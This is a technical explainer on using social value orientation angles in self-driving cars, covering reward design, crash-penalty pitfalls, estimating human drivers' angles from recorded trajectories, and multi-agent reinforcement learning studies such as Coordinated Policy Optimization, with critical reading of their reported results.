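Engineers can't learn the true size of another driver's unit by watching the driver, so they can't use it to correct for the difference in scale. They might learn that the merging driver dislikes hard braking twice as much as a five-second delay, and record these as −2 and −1. The numbers −4 and −2 describe the driver equally well, because they lead to the same choices. But a car that takes the merging driver into account will behave differently depending on which pair it uses. Economists and philosophers call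 this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of welfare. People's choices reveal how they rank their own outcomes and, if they choose between gambles, how far apart those outcomes are relative to one another, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's.

Putting everyone on a common scale doesn't solve the problem, because the scale depends on which options are available. An engineer might set each driver's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. In the original merge, the main-lane driver's rewards range over 7 units and the merging driver's over 9. Yielding instead of keeping speed then lowers the main-lane driver's scaled reward by 2/7 and raises the merging driver's by 6/9, so the main-lane driver yields if their angle is above 23.2°. If stopping were unavailable, the ranges would shrink to 2 and 8, and the main-lane driver would yield only above 53.1°. Main-lane drivers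 at 30° and 50° would never choose to stop, but removing that option makes both keep their speed instead of yielding.

Psychologists count in money and ignore differences in what a dollar is worth to each person. Time is the closest equivalent on the road. If a second counts the same for everyone, the car treats someone driving to a hospital like someone out sightseeing, which is sometimes wrong. But the choice is explicit, so other people can check and dispute it.

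### When the formula rewards a crash

Suppose a crash harms each of two drivers by 100 units. Its utility is −100 × (cos φ + sin φ), which is −100 at 0° and −141 at 45°. At −45° the two terms cancel, so the crash has no effect on the car's reward. Below that angle the utility is positive. At −60° it is +36.6, and a car trained on this reward would learn to cause crashes.

The penalty becomes dangerously small well before it reaches zero. At −40°, a crash counts the same as losing 16 units of the car's own reward, although the car actually loses 100. The angle at which the two parties' losses cancel moves closer to 0° when the other party is hurt more, because a crash has a positive utility whenever tan φ is below −(own loss ÷ other's loss). In the road-crossing game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, a collision replaces a player's whole score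 with −100 for the vehicle and −150 for the pedestrian. If a vehicle combined those two penalties, they would cancel at −33.7°. If a lorry lost 10 units by hitting a cyclist who lost 100, the losses would cancel at −5.7°.

Positive angles can also weaken the crash penalty. Crosato and colleagues put the crash cost of −100 in the car's own reward, along with 40 for reaching the goal and a speed term of −4. The pedestrian's reward contains only their progress across the road. At 20°, the crash cost outweighs up to 275 units of the pedestrian's reward. At 80° it outweighs only 17.6, and at 90° it would have no weight at all. The more weight the car gives to the pedestrian's reward, the weaker its penalty for hitting them. In tests at angles up to 80°, none of the cars hit a pedestrian, even when the pedestrian ignored the car. The pedestrian's reward may have helped prevent collisions, since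 it falls towards zero as the car gets close.

### Keeping crashes out of the trade

The simplest precaution is to allow only angles from 0° to 90°, as Crosato and colleagues and *RACE-SM* do, so that no car gains from another's injury. Researchers who want to simulate competitive human drivers can't use this restriction. It also doesn't stop the crash penalty from shrinking at high angles if that penalty appears only in the car's own reward.

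*RACE-SM* also keeps the crash penalty outside the mixture. A car that crashes receives a reward of −20 for that moment, regardless of its angle or the other drivers' losses. *SocialDriveGen* puts safety inside the mixture and the car's task outside it, so every car gives its task full weight, but a negative angle still rewards a car when another driver becomes less safe. That may suit generating adversarial traffic, but it would be a poor design for a car on the road.

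Even with a crash penalty outside the mixture, the car will risk a crash if it expects to gain enough. If forcing a merge gains 0.5 units and raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point, a penalty of 20 reduces the expected gain by only 0.2, so the car forces the merge. The engineer can raise the penalty, but Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) point out in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that collision penalties make collisions rarer without ruling them out. A trained policy may also behave worse on roads unlike those in its training.

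The alternative is a constraint that the car may never break. Xu and colleagues place a safety filter between the policy and the controls. The policy outputs an acceleration and a steering movement, and the filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle then braked to a standstill along its route. If any vehicle would come too close to another or to the edge of its lane, the filter changes the policy's output only as much as needed to keep the required clearance. Many older filters check only the next step, so they can let cars reach positions from which no permitted braking or steering is safe.

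In simulations based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, cars with this filter had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. But the filter's guarantee assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate, broadcast their positions and routes without delay, start from a safe position, and move exactly as the model predicts. Human drivers don't broadcast their routes, so the guarantee doesn't cover mixed traffic, the setting for which researchers most often propose SVO.

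Filters can also be slow. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) argues that the calculations become difficult when many vehicles constrain each other at an intersection, and builds the safety condition into the training reward instead. This teaches the policy to propose safer actions, but a reward can't guarantee them. Xu and colleagues use one safety condition both as a reward in early training and as a filter on the road. They report that their filter keeps up with dense traffic because each vehicle calculates only its own controls.

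If the filter works, the angle determines only who waits for whom. A competitive car could still block a merging driver as long as it kept the required clearance.

### A checklist for specifying the reward

- List every term in the car's own reward and in the other's reward, with its units. Mark any term in the car's own reward that already protects other people.
- Write down how the car will estimate the other's interests, and which of those estimates rest on assumptions about what people want.
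- Define who counts as "other", say whether the car itself is included, and decide what happens when nobody is in range.
- Choose a sum, a mean or weights. Then calculate the equivalent one-neighbour angle for the lightest and heaviest traffic the car will meet.
- Check that the car can't raise the others' part of its reward just by moving closer to some vehicles or away from others.
- Pick a concrete trade, such as losing 2 seconds so that another driver saves 6, and confirm that the car accepts or refuses it as intended. Repeat this after any change to the weights.
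- Compare each bonus for a completed manoeuvre with the most that any delayed driver could lose because of it.
- Calculate the utility of a crash at every angle in use, including crashes that hurt the other party far more than the car. It should be worse than any alternative the car could choose.
- Enforce the minimum safe clearance separately from the reward, and record what the method assumes about human drivers.

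## Estimating the angle from how people drive

An estimate of a human driver's angle can help a self-driving car predict whether the driver in the next lane will make room, and so decide whether to merge now or wait. Engineers can also collect estimates from many drivers and use them as a reference when they set the car's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues intended both uses. They define socially compliant driving as driving that other road users can predict, and argue that a car achieves this by behaving as much like a human driver as possible.

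A self-driving car has to estimate another driver's angle from how their vehicle moves, because it cannot give that driver a slider test.

### From a path to an angle

Schwarting and colleagues first estimate drivers' rewards using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the rewards that make recorded human driving most probable. The recordings come from NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle paths, and show traffic on Highway 101. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the algorithm estimates the weights. In their 2024 patent on the method, Schwarting and colleagues list possible features, including progress along the road, comfort, desired speed, tailgating, collision avoidance and position in the lane.

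The next step is to predict what a driver with those rewards and a given angle would do, which depends on what the other driver does, and vice versa. At a four-way stop, the car that arrived first can choose and the other can respond, but in a motorway merge it is often unclear who leads. Schwarting and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. To find it, they write down the mathematical conditions that each driver's best plan must satisfy and solve them all together, along with the safety constraints. Computing each driver's response to the other in turn until the plans stopped changing could take too long for a moving car.

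The car repeats this for a range of candidate angles and compares each predicted path with the one the driver actually took. If the two paths are a distance d apart, the candidate's likelihood is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how much error the method tolerates. If σ were 1 metre, a candidate that missed by 1 metre would be about 55 times as likely as one that missed by 3. A second version of the method scores a candidate by how close the observed path comes to being the best one for a driver with that angle.

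At each step of the planning loop, the car observes the other vehicles, updates its estimates of their angles, takes a value for its own angle, solves the game for everyone and carries out its own part of the solution. The rest of the solution is a forecast of what the others will do. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the car waits while two individualistic drivers go through, then turns when a third, altruistic driver slows down and opens a gap.

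### Predicting 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges from the Highway 101 recordings. They measured the squared distance between predicted and actual positions and scaled it so that the simplest method scored 1.

| How the method treats the drivers | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Each plans alone and treats the others as moving obstacles | 1.0 |
| They respond to each other, all at 0° | 0.947 |
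| They respond to each other, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| They respond to each other, with an angle that the method keeps updating | 0.753 |

The often-quoted 25% improvement is the difference between the first row and the last. About a fifth of it comes from the game alone, without SVO. The updated angle lowers the squared error by 20% compared with the individualistic game. Squaring also makes the gain look larger than it would in metres. A squared error of 0.753 corresponds to a typical miss about 13% shorter than the simplest method's.

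The best fixed angle in the third row is the one that fits each merge best, so it can differ from one merge to the next. If the method chose it after seeing the whole merge, 0.821 measures how well an angle can describe a merge that has already happened, and a car on the road might not do as well. The updated angle is closer to a real forecast because the method estimates it as the merge unfolds.

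In both rows, the model also adjusts the angle for each merge, which the 0° game does not do. Adjusting almost any number would reduce the error somewhat. A fairer test of SVO would adjust something unrelated to other people, such as each driver's preferred speed, and see whether the error fell as far, but the comparison doesn't include one. A driver who has begun to brake will usually keep braking for a moment, so a frequently updated angle may improve the forecast partly by recording what the driver has just done.

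Schwarting and colleagues also learned the rewards from NGSIM, the dataset the test merges came from. They don't say in their main text whether they excluded the test merges when learning the rewards. Any overlap could have helped all three versions of the game, so it would cast more doubt on the 25% than on the differences between the versions.

### When cars barely interact

If none of a driver's options affects the merging car, its reward is the same for all of them. The sin φ term of the utility then can't change how the options rank, so competitive, individualistic and prosocial drivers all prefer the same one.

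The invented merge shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose an observer first treats the four conventional angles as equally likely, then sees the main-lane driver ease off and open a gap. The table gives the probability of each angle after this observation, assuming drivers choose options with probability proportional to exp(U). In the last column, the merging car is so far away that its reward is 0 whatever the main-lane driver does.

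| Angle | Merging car alongside | Merging car too far away to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 0° | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| 45° | 71.2% | 22.5% |
| 90° | 21.5% | 40.4% |

Easing off is good evidence that a driver is prosocial when the merging car is alongside, but when that car is far away, the observer can't use it to tell a prosocial driver from a competitive one. The altruistic angle, 90°, then comes out as the most likely, because a driver at that angle gives no weight to their own delay and so, under this rule, is as likely to slow down for no reason as to do anything else. An estimator of this kind can therefore mistake aimless driving for altruism.

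Schwarting and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated merge in which the other car's true angle was 80°. Early on, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It quickly converged on 80° as the self-driving car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. After the merge, the estimate drifted away from 80° and became more uncertain again. The self-driving car therefore had a good estimate only around the time it needed one, which is useful for merging but leaves little time to plan ahead.

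This test shows that the calculation can recover an angle when one exists, as it did for the simulated car, whose angle the researchers set. Nobody knows the true angle of a driver on Highway 101, or whether a single angle describes how that driver makes decisions.

Even a strong interaction may reveal only a range for a driver's angle. If the main-lane driver in the invented merge always takes the best option, easing off means their angle is between 18.4° and 78.7°. The observer would need to see the same driver face other trade-offs to narrow the range.

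### Mistaking a reward for a preference

An estimator compares a driver's behaviour with what the assumed rewards predict, and attributes the difference to the angle. Suppose an individualist in the invented merge dislikes having another car squeeze in just ahead, so much that keeping speed would mean losing 3 units to worry. They ease off because that loses them only 2. An observer who leaves the worry out of the assumed rewards sees someone give up 2 units so that another driver gains 6, and concludes that the angle is above 18.4°, even though the driver was considering only their own reward.

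The error can also make someone look hostile. An individualist who closes the gap to save time will seem competitive if the assumed rewards leave out the time saved.

Schwarting and colleagues learn the rewards from real driving, which should make them roughly right for a typical driver in the recordings. But individual drivers differ in how cautious or hurried they are. One version of the method in Schwarting and colleagues' patent uses the same utility function for every other road user. In that version, a driver who dislikes short gaps more than most people could look prosocial, and one in more of a hurry could look selfish.

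A driver's expectations about others can also mislead an observer. On the road, unlike in the decomposed game, the other person can act too, and even an individualist will give way to someone who is clearly not going to stop. The equilibrium calculation accounts for this by assuming that each driver correctly anticipates the other. But a merge with the structure of Chicken has two equilibria, one for each order of passing. If the solver finds the one in which the main-lane driver goes first, and that driver actually gives way, the method may account for the difference by estimating a higher angle for that driver.

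These errors matter less for prediction than for the human reference point. An angle that is wrong about a driver's motives may still predict the driver's next few seconds well if the car uses it with the same rewards that produced it. But if an engineer copies the angle into a car with different rewards, it can produce more or less considerate driving.

### Estimating drivers' goals as well

Li and colleagues deal with part of this problem by jointly estimating what drivers want for themselves and how they treat others. Their model combines the four categories with seven possible sets of weights on a driver's own safety, progress and effort. Those weights make no difference to an altruist, so the model has seven kinds of driver in each of the other three categories and one kind of altruist, for a total of 22.

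The car starts by treating all 22 kinds of driver as equally likely. Every time the other vehicle moves, a Bayesian filter multiplies the probability of each kind by how likely that kind was to make the movement, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The table for the invented merge shows one such step with four kinds of driver. The method in the 2019 study predicts the other driver's behavior from the single most likely angle. Li and colleagues' car instead averages over all 22 kinds, weighted by their probabilities, so its plan can allow for the chance that a driver who looks cooperative is actually uncooperative.

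In one simulation, the merging car began to move in behind an altruistic driver. The driver noticed and slowed down, and the filter correctly identified them as altruistic. The car then accelerated and merged in front instead. Starting to merge gave the other driver something to respond to, which is one way to estimate an angle when two cars would otherwise barely interact. With a human driver, the car would have to do this early enough to withdraw safely.

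Li and colleagues tested the predictions on 6,774 vehicle paths from highD, a collection of motorway recordings. For forecasts of up to nine seconds, the average error stayed below 4 metres, about the length of a car. They don't report the error of the same model without SVO, so the result doesn't show how much the four categories contributed. The paths last 28,078 seconds in total, or about four seconds each, so the results for the longest forecasts probably come from few of them.

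A simulated competitive driver who cared only about travel time also matched the path of a real overtaking manoeuvre well for six seconds. But an individualist in a hurry would have a reason to overtake too, so the match is weak evidence that the real driver was competitive.

To test the whole system, Li and colleagues substituted their simulated car for 75 human drivers who had merged in the highD recordings, and it merged successfully every time. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so a driver who had made room for the original human made the same room for the simulated car, however it behaved. The test therefore shows that the car can find a gap in real traffic, but not whether it correctly judged how people would respond to it.

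### Calculating an angle from speed and distance

The methods described so far compare what a driver did with what drivers at different angles would have done. Some researchers instead calculate an angle directly from the movement of the two vehicles.

*Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, by Tong and others, scores each vehicle by its speed divided by its distance from the point where the two paths cross. The angle is

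φ = arctan (other's score ÷ own score)

Speed divided by distance is 1 over the time the vehicle would take to arrive at its present speed, so the tangent of the angle is the driver's own arrival time divided by the other's. A driver 4 seconds from the crossing point, facing someone 1 second away, has an angle of 76°, close to altruistic, and the other driver has an angle of 14°. The two angles always add up to 90°, so two drivers could never both be rated altruistic or both selfish. A driver would also be rated altruistic simply for arriving later.

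The paper derives the formula by finding the angle that maximizes the driver's utility for the two current scores. This is the angle at which a driver would be most satisfied with the current situation, but inferring a preference requires knowing what else the driver could have done, and the formula doesn't include any alternatives.

The paper still uses the measure to train a simulated car to copy recorded human driving. The reward penalises the car when its angle differs from the human driver's at the same moment. In effect, this teaches the car to reproduce which vehicle is ahead on the approach to the crossing, and by how much. The angles would not change if both vehicles drove at half speed, so the reward also needs separate terms for speed and for the time the crossing takes. The paper reports that the resulting paths were closer to the recorded ones than those from plain behaviour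 cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions directly.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, use an even simpler ratio to help a car that is changing lanes predict whether the driver behind it in the next lane will yield or pass. Every tenth of a second, they divide the distance the car has moved by the distance the other driver has moved, and take the arctangent. If both vehicles are moving at the same speed, the result is 45°. If the car is doing 30 m/s and the other driver 20 m/s, it is 56°, even if the other driver is slow only because they are stuck behind a lorry.

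The angle then enters a Bayesian network, a directed graph that links a driver's hidden intention to things the car can measure. The measurements are the angle and the relative speed, acceleration and distance of the two vehicles. To calculate the probability of yielding, the network multiplies the likelihoods of each measurement given that the driver intends to yield. This treats the measurements as unrelated once the intention is known. But the angle and the relative speed are both calculated from the same two speeds, so counting them as separate evidence will tend to push the probability too close to 0 or 1.

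Wang and colleagues fitted the network to 36 lane changes from Highway 101, of which 16 ended in yielding and 20 in passing. They report that yielding drivers had more prosocial angles. This result was likely from the start, because yielding drivers slow down, which raises the angle. The researchers also used the angles, along with who went first, to label the cases as yielding or passing. The 2,196 video frames amount to a smaller sample than that, because each lane change supplied 61 consecutive frames, many of them nearly identical.

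In simulated lane changes, a car that used the estimated intention crashed in 7.5% of 5,000 trials. The best of the five comparison policies, which had no such estimate, crashed in 14.8%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of SVO, because the car also used the other three measurements. The surrounding vehicles followed standard rules for car-following and changing lanes, including MOBIL, and had no SVO angle to estimate.

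### Trait or circumstance

Slider scores change little from week to week, and Wang and colleagues call SVO a stable personality trait. But the angles they calculate rise or fall within a single lane change of about six seconds. The estimate also shifts in Schwarting and colleagues' main example. A driver in the motorway lane first leaves too small a gap for a merging car, and the estimate is individualistic. A few seconds later the driver drops back, and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes up and the estimate becomes individualistic again.

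Someone's concern for others seems unlikely to change that fast, and a constant angle could produce the same behaviour. If a main-lane driver in the invented merge has an angle of 15°, they keep their speed while the merging driver stands to lose 6 units, because the threshold for yielding is 18.4°. As the slip road runs out, that loss grows to 8 units and the threshold falls to 14.0°, so the main-lane driver yields. An observer who still uses the figure of 6 will wrongly conclude that the driver's angle has risen above 18.4°.

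Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers on Highway 101 were more competitive than the others (P < 0.002, with estimates averaged over each interaction). This also suggests that circumstances affect the estimated angle. Everyone on a motorway had to join it, so the two groups are mostly the same sort of people in different positions. Merging drivers are also running out of road, and if the model's reward function understates this urgency, they will look more selfish than they are.

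Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could become more competitive while merging, as human drivers seem to. But if those drivers looked competitive only because they were running out of lane, a car that copied their angle could put a negative weight on other people's rewards, when a larger penalty for its own delay would have been enough.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) found a similar pattern at junctions where drivers turn left across oncoming traffic. It estimates a related measure, the interaction preference value, from recorded paths, and found different patterns for drivers turning left and drivers going straight. The paper also concludes that people sometimes act competitively to coordinate. For instance, a driver who speeds up early can make it clear who is going first, which saves both drivers from hesitating. An estimator based only on acceleration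 would record this as a lack of consideration.

Existing recordings make it hard to tell whether a driver's behaviour reflects the person or the situation. The highD collection covers 110,500 vehicles driving a total of 44,500 kilometres, or about 400 metres each on average. That is enough to observe one merge, but not to see whether a driver who refuses to make room would also refuse on another day. Researchers would need to follow the same people through many merges, both when they are joining the motorway and when they are already on it.

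One use described in Schwarting and colleagues' patent is a central server that could estimate drivers' SVO and share the results with nearby self-driving cars. If the angle is a trait, a car could benefit from data another car collected a kilometre back. If it mainly reflects the situation, a driver who refused to make room because a lorry was close behind would be wrongly rated as selfish, and cars at the next junction would predict the driver's behaviour less well than with no estimate.

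## Training a policy to drive at a given angle

Schwarting and colleagues' car solves a game at every time step to determine how to drive at a given angle. Training a policy moves most of that computation to before the drive. An engineer writes the angle into the reward and trains the policy in a simulator. On the road, the policy only has to turn each observation into an action, but a new angle may require new training.

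The 2025 review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* separates methods that imitate human drivers from methods that combine reinforcement learning with a model of utility such as SVO. The first three methods in the table use reinforcement learning, and the last is a form of imitation.

| Route | What the engineer supplies | What a change of angle requires |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per angle | Both rewards and one angle | A new training run |
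| Angle-conditioned policy | Both rewards and a range of angles | A different input, if training covered that angle |
| Angle learned during training | Both rewards and a measure of success for all the cars together | Another route, because the algorithm picks the angle |
| Style steered from demonstrations | Recorded driving, both rewards and a target angle | A new training run on the same recordings |

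### One policy for each angle

Toghi and colleagues use the first approach in their study of social coordination, where four automated cars share a motorway with 20 simulated human drivers and one vehicle has to merge. Their policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. The car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but early in training it acts at random to learn what each action leads to. The network learns from samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer.

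This works well for a single learner in a stable environment, but with four learners the environment keeps changing. For example, an automated car might slow down to open a gap and be hit by the automated car behind it, which still drives almost at random. The first car learns that opening a gap leads to a crash. Later the car behind learns to keep its distance, so opening a gap would now be safe, but the old crash is still in the buffer and the first car keeps learning from it.

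The result of a car's action depends on the situation and on the policies of all the other cars. An algorithm that trains one car treats the others as part of an environment that researchers call non-stationary, because it changes whenever the other cars learn. The algorithm's estimates can keep going out of date as each car adapts to behaviour that the others have already abandoned.

Toghi and colleagues' remedy is to let the cars learn in turn:

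1. Freeze the networks of all the automated cars except one.
2. Update that car's network four times, using samples from the buffer.
3. Copy the new network to all the other cars.
4. Move on to the next car, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

The environment still changes, but only when the cars receive a new copy of the network, and each change is small. The buffer can still contain experiences from when the cars had older networks. Toghi and colleagues report that repeated training runs converged on similar policies, which is encouraging. But they don't compare their method with one where the cars learn simultaneously, so the results don't show how much the turn-taking helped.

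When training at any angle, they sampled experiences from around the merge more often, because most of an episode is ordinary cruising, in which the angle makes little difference. This worked better than the common method of favouring experiences according to their reward. They also chose starting positions and speeds for the merging vehicle that made merging possible but not trivial. If the vehicle could always merge unaided, a selfish car and a considerate one would learn the same behaviour.

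The policy must also be able to recognise the road users its reward refers to. When Toghi and colleagues told each car which of its neighbours were automated, failed merges fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. In a separate test, they made sure that the cars always observed the merging vehicle, and failures fell from 4.2% to 1.7%.

The main drawback of this approach is the amount of repeated training. Toghi and colleagues trained each policy for at least 10,000 simulated episodes, and they needed a large set of policies to compare different angles. Another drawback is that every car practises with partners that share its angle, and may come to depend on them. When all four automated cars were considerate, 12.2% of merges failed, compared with 74.4% when only one was. Toghi and colleagues had designed the scenario so that no car could solve it alone, so little can be inferred about ordinary merges from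 the size of this difference. But the first considerate cars on a real motorway would have few partners, and a policy trained in a group of four might make sacrifices that achieve nothing.

### One policy that takes the angle as an input

An angle-conditioned policy avoids the need to train a separate policy for each angle. During training, the simulator draws an angle for each car, uses it to calculate the car's reward, and gives it to the policy along with the car's observations. The policy learns to respond differently to the same gap at 10° and at 60°. After training, an engineer can change the driving style by changing the angle.

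In a pilot experiment on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained a policy by giving each car a random angle between 0° and 90° in every episode. They then tested it at different angles, setting all the cars to the same angle in each test. The share of cars that reached their destinations peaked at an angle between the extremes, so giving some weight to neighbours helped the cars as a group.

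The pilot also shows why such tests are hard to interpret. In training, a car set to 80° shared the road with cars set to many different angles, and many of those cars would take any gap it left. In the test, every other car was also set to 80° and tended to wait. The policy had little practice in traffic like that, so part of the decline at either extreme may be due to the unfamiliar traffic rather than the angle itself.

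A network trained on a range of angles also has more to learn. In the invented merge, the best action switches from keeping speed to yielding at 18.4°, and this switching point moves whenever the rewards change. If the network's output changes gradually around that point, the car may brake only partly at nearby angles, which could be worse for both drivers than either keeping speed or yielding. A policy trained at a single angle only has to learn the best action on its side of the switching point.

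Large-scale self-play suggests that one network can learn many driving styles. In self-play, every car runs a copy of the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human examples. They varied the weights in each car's reward and gave those weights to the policy as inputs, so one network learned to drive both cautiously and aggressively. An SVO angle could be another such input, but its effect would be harder to learn than a comfort weight's, because the other driver's reward depends on what several other cars do next.

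Training with a mix of angles may help even an engineer who wants only one of them. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained groups of agents in two games in which selfish play harms the group. Agents from groups with a variety of orientations tended to learn more general and more successful policies than agents from uniform groups. The games used simple characters on a grid, so the finding may not carry over to traffic. The agents also lost reward when the actual split between their own rewards and the group's departed from a target angle, whereas the mixture formula uses the angle to set weights and doesn't fix the resulting split.

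### Letting training find the angle

After their pilot, Peng and colleagues point out that searching for a good angle by hand is laborious. Their main method, Coordinated Policy Optimization, adjusts the angle while the cars are learning to drive. Every car in the simulation learns, and all of them share one policy, which controls steering and acceleration. A car's own reward is its progress along its route, plus a bonus for arriving or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The neighbours' reward is the mean reward of the vehicles within 10 metres.

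The method keeps the two rewards apart for as long as possible. One neural network, called a value network, predicts how much reward of its own a car will collect from its present situation onwards. A second predicts how much its neighbours will collect. After each action, the algorithm compares what happened with each prediction:

advantage = reward received + 0.99 × predicted value of the new situation − predicted value of the old one

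A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than expected. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The algorithm then mixes the two advantages by the angle,

mixed advantage = cos φ × own advantage + sin φ × neighbours' advantage

and makes actions with a positive mixed advantage more likely.

In the invented merge, suppose the main-lane driver is expected to keep their speed but yields. The driver's own advantage is −2 and the neighbour's is 6. At 10°, the mixed advantage is −0.93, so the algorithm discourages yielding. At 30°, it is 1.27, so the algorithm encourages yielding. Mixing the rewards first and predicting their total would give the same result on average, because expected rewards add up. But a network that predicted the mixture would become inaccurate whenever the angle changed, which happens throughout training in this method.

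Each car draws its angle from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of 0° and a small spread. The outer part of the method adjusts both. A third value network predicts the average reward of all the cars on the road, and the algorithm uses this prediction to identify actions that were followed by better results for the whole population. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower mean angle would have made the policy take more of those actions, and moves the mean in that direction.

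The mathematics of this step is a chain of two effects. One is how the population's results change when the policy changes, and the other is how the policy changes when the angle does. The second effect works through the mixed advantage, which changes with the angle at a rate of

cos φ × neighbours' advantage − sin φ × own advantage

At 0° the second term disappears, so the rate equals the neighbours' advantage. Raising the angle from 0° makes the policy favour actions that helped the neighbours. If those actions also helped the whole population, the algorithm raises the mean angle. In the merge, the driver who yields loses 2 units and the other gains 6, so the mean would rise.

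These cars all learn at once, so each car's neighbours change their behaviour while it is learning. The algorithm limits this problem by discarding old experiences before each round of learning and restricting how far one update can change the policy. A car therefore never learns from a crash with a much earlier version of its neighbour. When Peng and colleagues gave the value networks information about nearby cars, training became less stable, perhaps because the set of nearby cars changes from moment to moment.

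As Peng and colleagues describe it, the final policy's only inputs are the car's observations: its own movement, its route and 72 distance readings. If the angle isn't an input, the policy has a single driving style, and an engineer can't set it to drive at 30°. The random spread of angles in training wouldn't create variety either, because averaging over a normal distribution shrinks cos φ and sin φ by the same factor. The policy therefore receives roughly the same training as if every car were at the mean angle, with some noise added.

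### How well the learned angle worked

Peng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, with eight training runs per method in each setting. A run covers about 55 hours of traffic, which amounts to more than 2,000 hours of driving when about 40 cars are on the road. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations. Selfish training uses only each car's own reward.

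| Setting (cars at the start) | Selfish | Mean angle held at 0° | Neighbours' reward only | Learned angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (40) | 70.81 ± 1.95 | 62.38 ± 7.26 | 65.70 ± 2.21 | 73.67 ± 3.71 |
| Intersection (30) | 60.47 ± 5.79 | 70.23 ± 2.72 | 66.83 ± 2.16 | 78.97 ± 4.23 |
| Tollgate (40) | 82.90 ± 2.81 | 60.47 ± 5.80 | 57.30 ± 3.46 | 86.13 ± 1.76 |
| Bottleneck (20) | 72.43 ± 3.79 | 71.29 ± 3.27 | 71.62 ± 1.22 | 79.68 ± 2.91 |
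| Car park (10) | 61.05 ± 2.81 | 59.14 ± 1.29 | 6.34 ± 1.44 | 65.04 ± 1.59 |

Cars with a learned angle did best in every setting, but their lead over selfishly trained cars is convincing in only two. At the intersection, which has no traffic lights, the lead is more than 18 percentage points. Selfish cars rushed into the middle and jammed it, while cars with a learned angle tended to wait for each other. The lead at the bottleneck, about 7 points, is also larger than the spread between runs. At the roundabout, the lead is less than 3 points, which is within the spread, and the ranges also overlap at the tollgate and in the car park.

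Peng and colleagues report in their appendix that the mean angle tended to rise gradually from 0°, at a different speed in each setting, while the spread shrank. The algorithm moved toward more considerate cars because doing so raised the average reward, without being told to prefer them.

Cars in the column with the mean held at 0° drew angles from a narrow distribution around 0°, so on average their reward was as selfish as in selfish training. Yet their success rate was almost 10 points higher at the intersection, 8 points lower at the roundabout and 22 points lower at the tollgate. (The tollgate figure is identical to the one for selfish cars at the intersection, so it may be a copying error.) About half of the improvement over selfish training at the intersection therefore appeared without the cars favouring their neighbours on average. Noise in the angle, or some other difference between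 the two training procedures, can evidently shift the results by more than most of the gains in the last column.

The experiment also didn't compare the learned angle with a fixed angle near the pilot's peak, the comparison that would matter most to an engineer choosing between the routes. Its fixed distribution was centred on 0°, which the pilot had already suggested was too low. A fixed angle near the peak might have done as well as the learned one, though finding it would have required a search. The results therefore support raising the angle above 0°, but not the claim that automatic adjustment finds a better angle than a person would.

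Peng and colleagues also tested mixed traffic by replacing some of the trained cars with cars that followed fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, which the trained cars had never encountered. With a quarter of the cars replaced, the success rate at the tollgate fell from 82.90% to 43.60% for selfish training but only from 86.13% to 85.72% for the learned angle. At the intersection, with three quarters replaced, it was 54.35% for selfish training and 82.05% for the learned angle. In the car park, however, with three quarters replaced, the learned angle did worse than selfish training, at 38.51% against 49.69%. This may be because cars that wait for a neighbour to cooperate do badly when most neighbours can't.

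Peng and colleagues describe cars that yield, queue and even reverse to make room, though some also cut in, which in one case caused a crash. They note that yielding can serve a car's own long-term interest, because a crash ends its journey. Yielding therefore doesn't prove that the neighbours' reward influenced the car.

### Why training on everyone's reward failed

When Peng and colleagues trained every car on the average reward of all the cars instead of using an angle, the success rate was 0% in all five settings.

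They blame the credit assignment problem. If a car brakes to let someone in and the average reward of 40 cars rises over the next second, the braking may have helped, or the rise may have come from three cars arriving on the far side of the roundabout. If the cars' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, averaging makes the effect of one car's action on its own reward 40 times smaller but the random variation only about 6 times smaller, so the algorithm would need roughly 40 times as much experience to detect the same effect. Early in training, a car that can't yet follow its lane needs clear feedback about its steering, and the average reward provides almost none.

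Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because the success rate was also 0% in the car park, which started with only 10 cars. Another possible cause is that training counts a car's reward only while the car is on the road. A car that arrives earns a small share of its own arrival bonus but loses its share of everything the others earn afterwards, including any gains from the space it leaves. A car could therefore collect more reward by never arriving, as long as other cars kept making progress.

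Neither explanation counts against altruism as a goal. Traffic in which nobody arrives has a poor average reward, so these cars did poorly on the objective that Peng and colleagues trained them to maximize. A result would count against altruism if the cars achieved a high average reward but the outcome was undesirable for some other reason.

The same average reward also works well in the outer part of Coordinated Policy Optimization. The algorithm uses it there to adjust only two numbers, the mean and the spread of the angle, and can pool every car's experience to estimate which way to move them. The direct version has to use it to train a whole neural network that starts out unable to drive.

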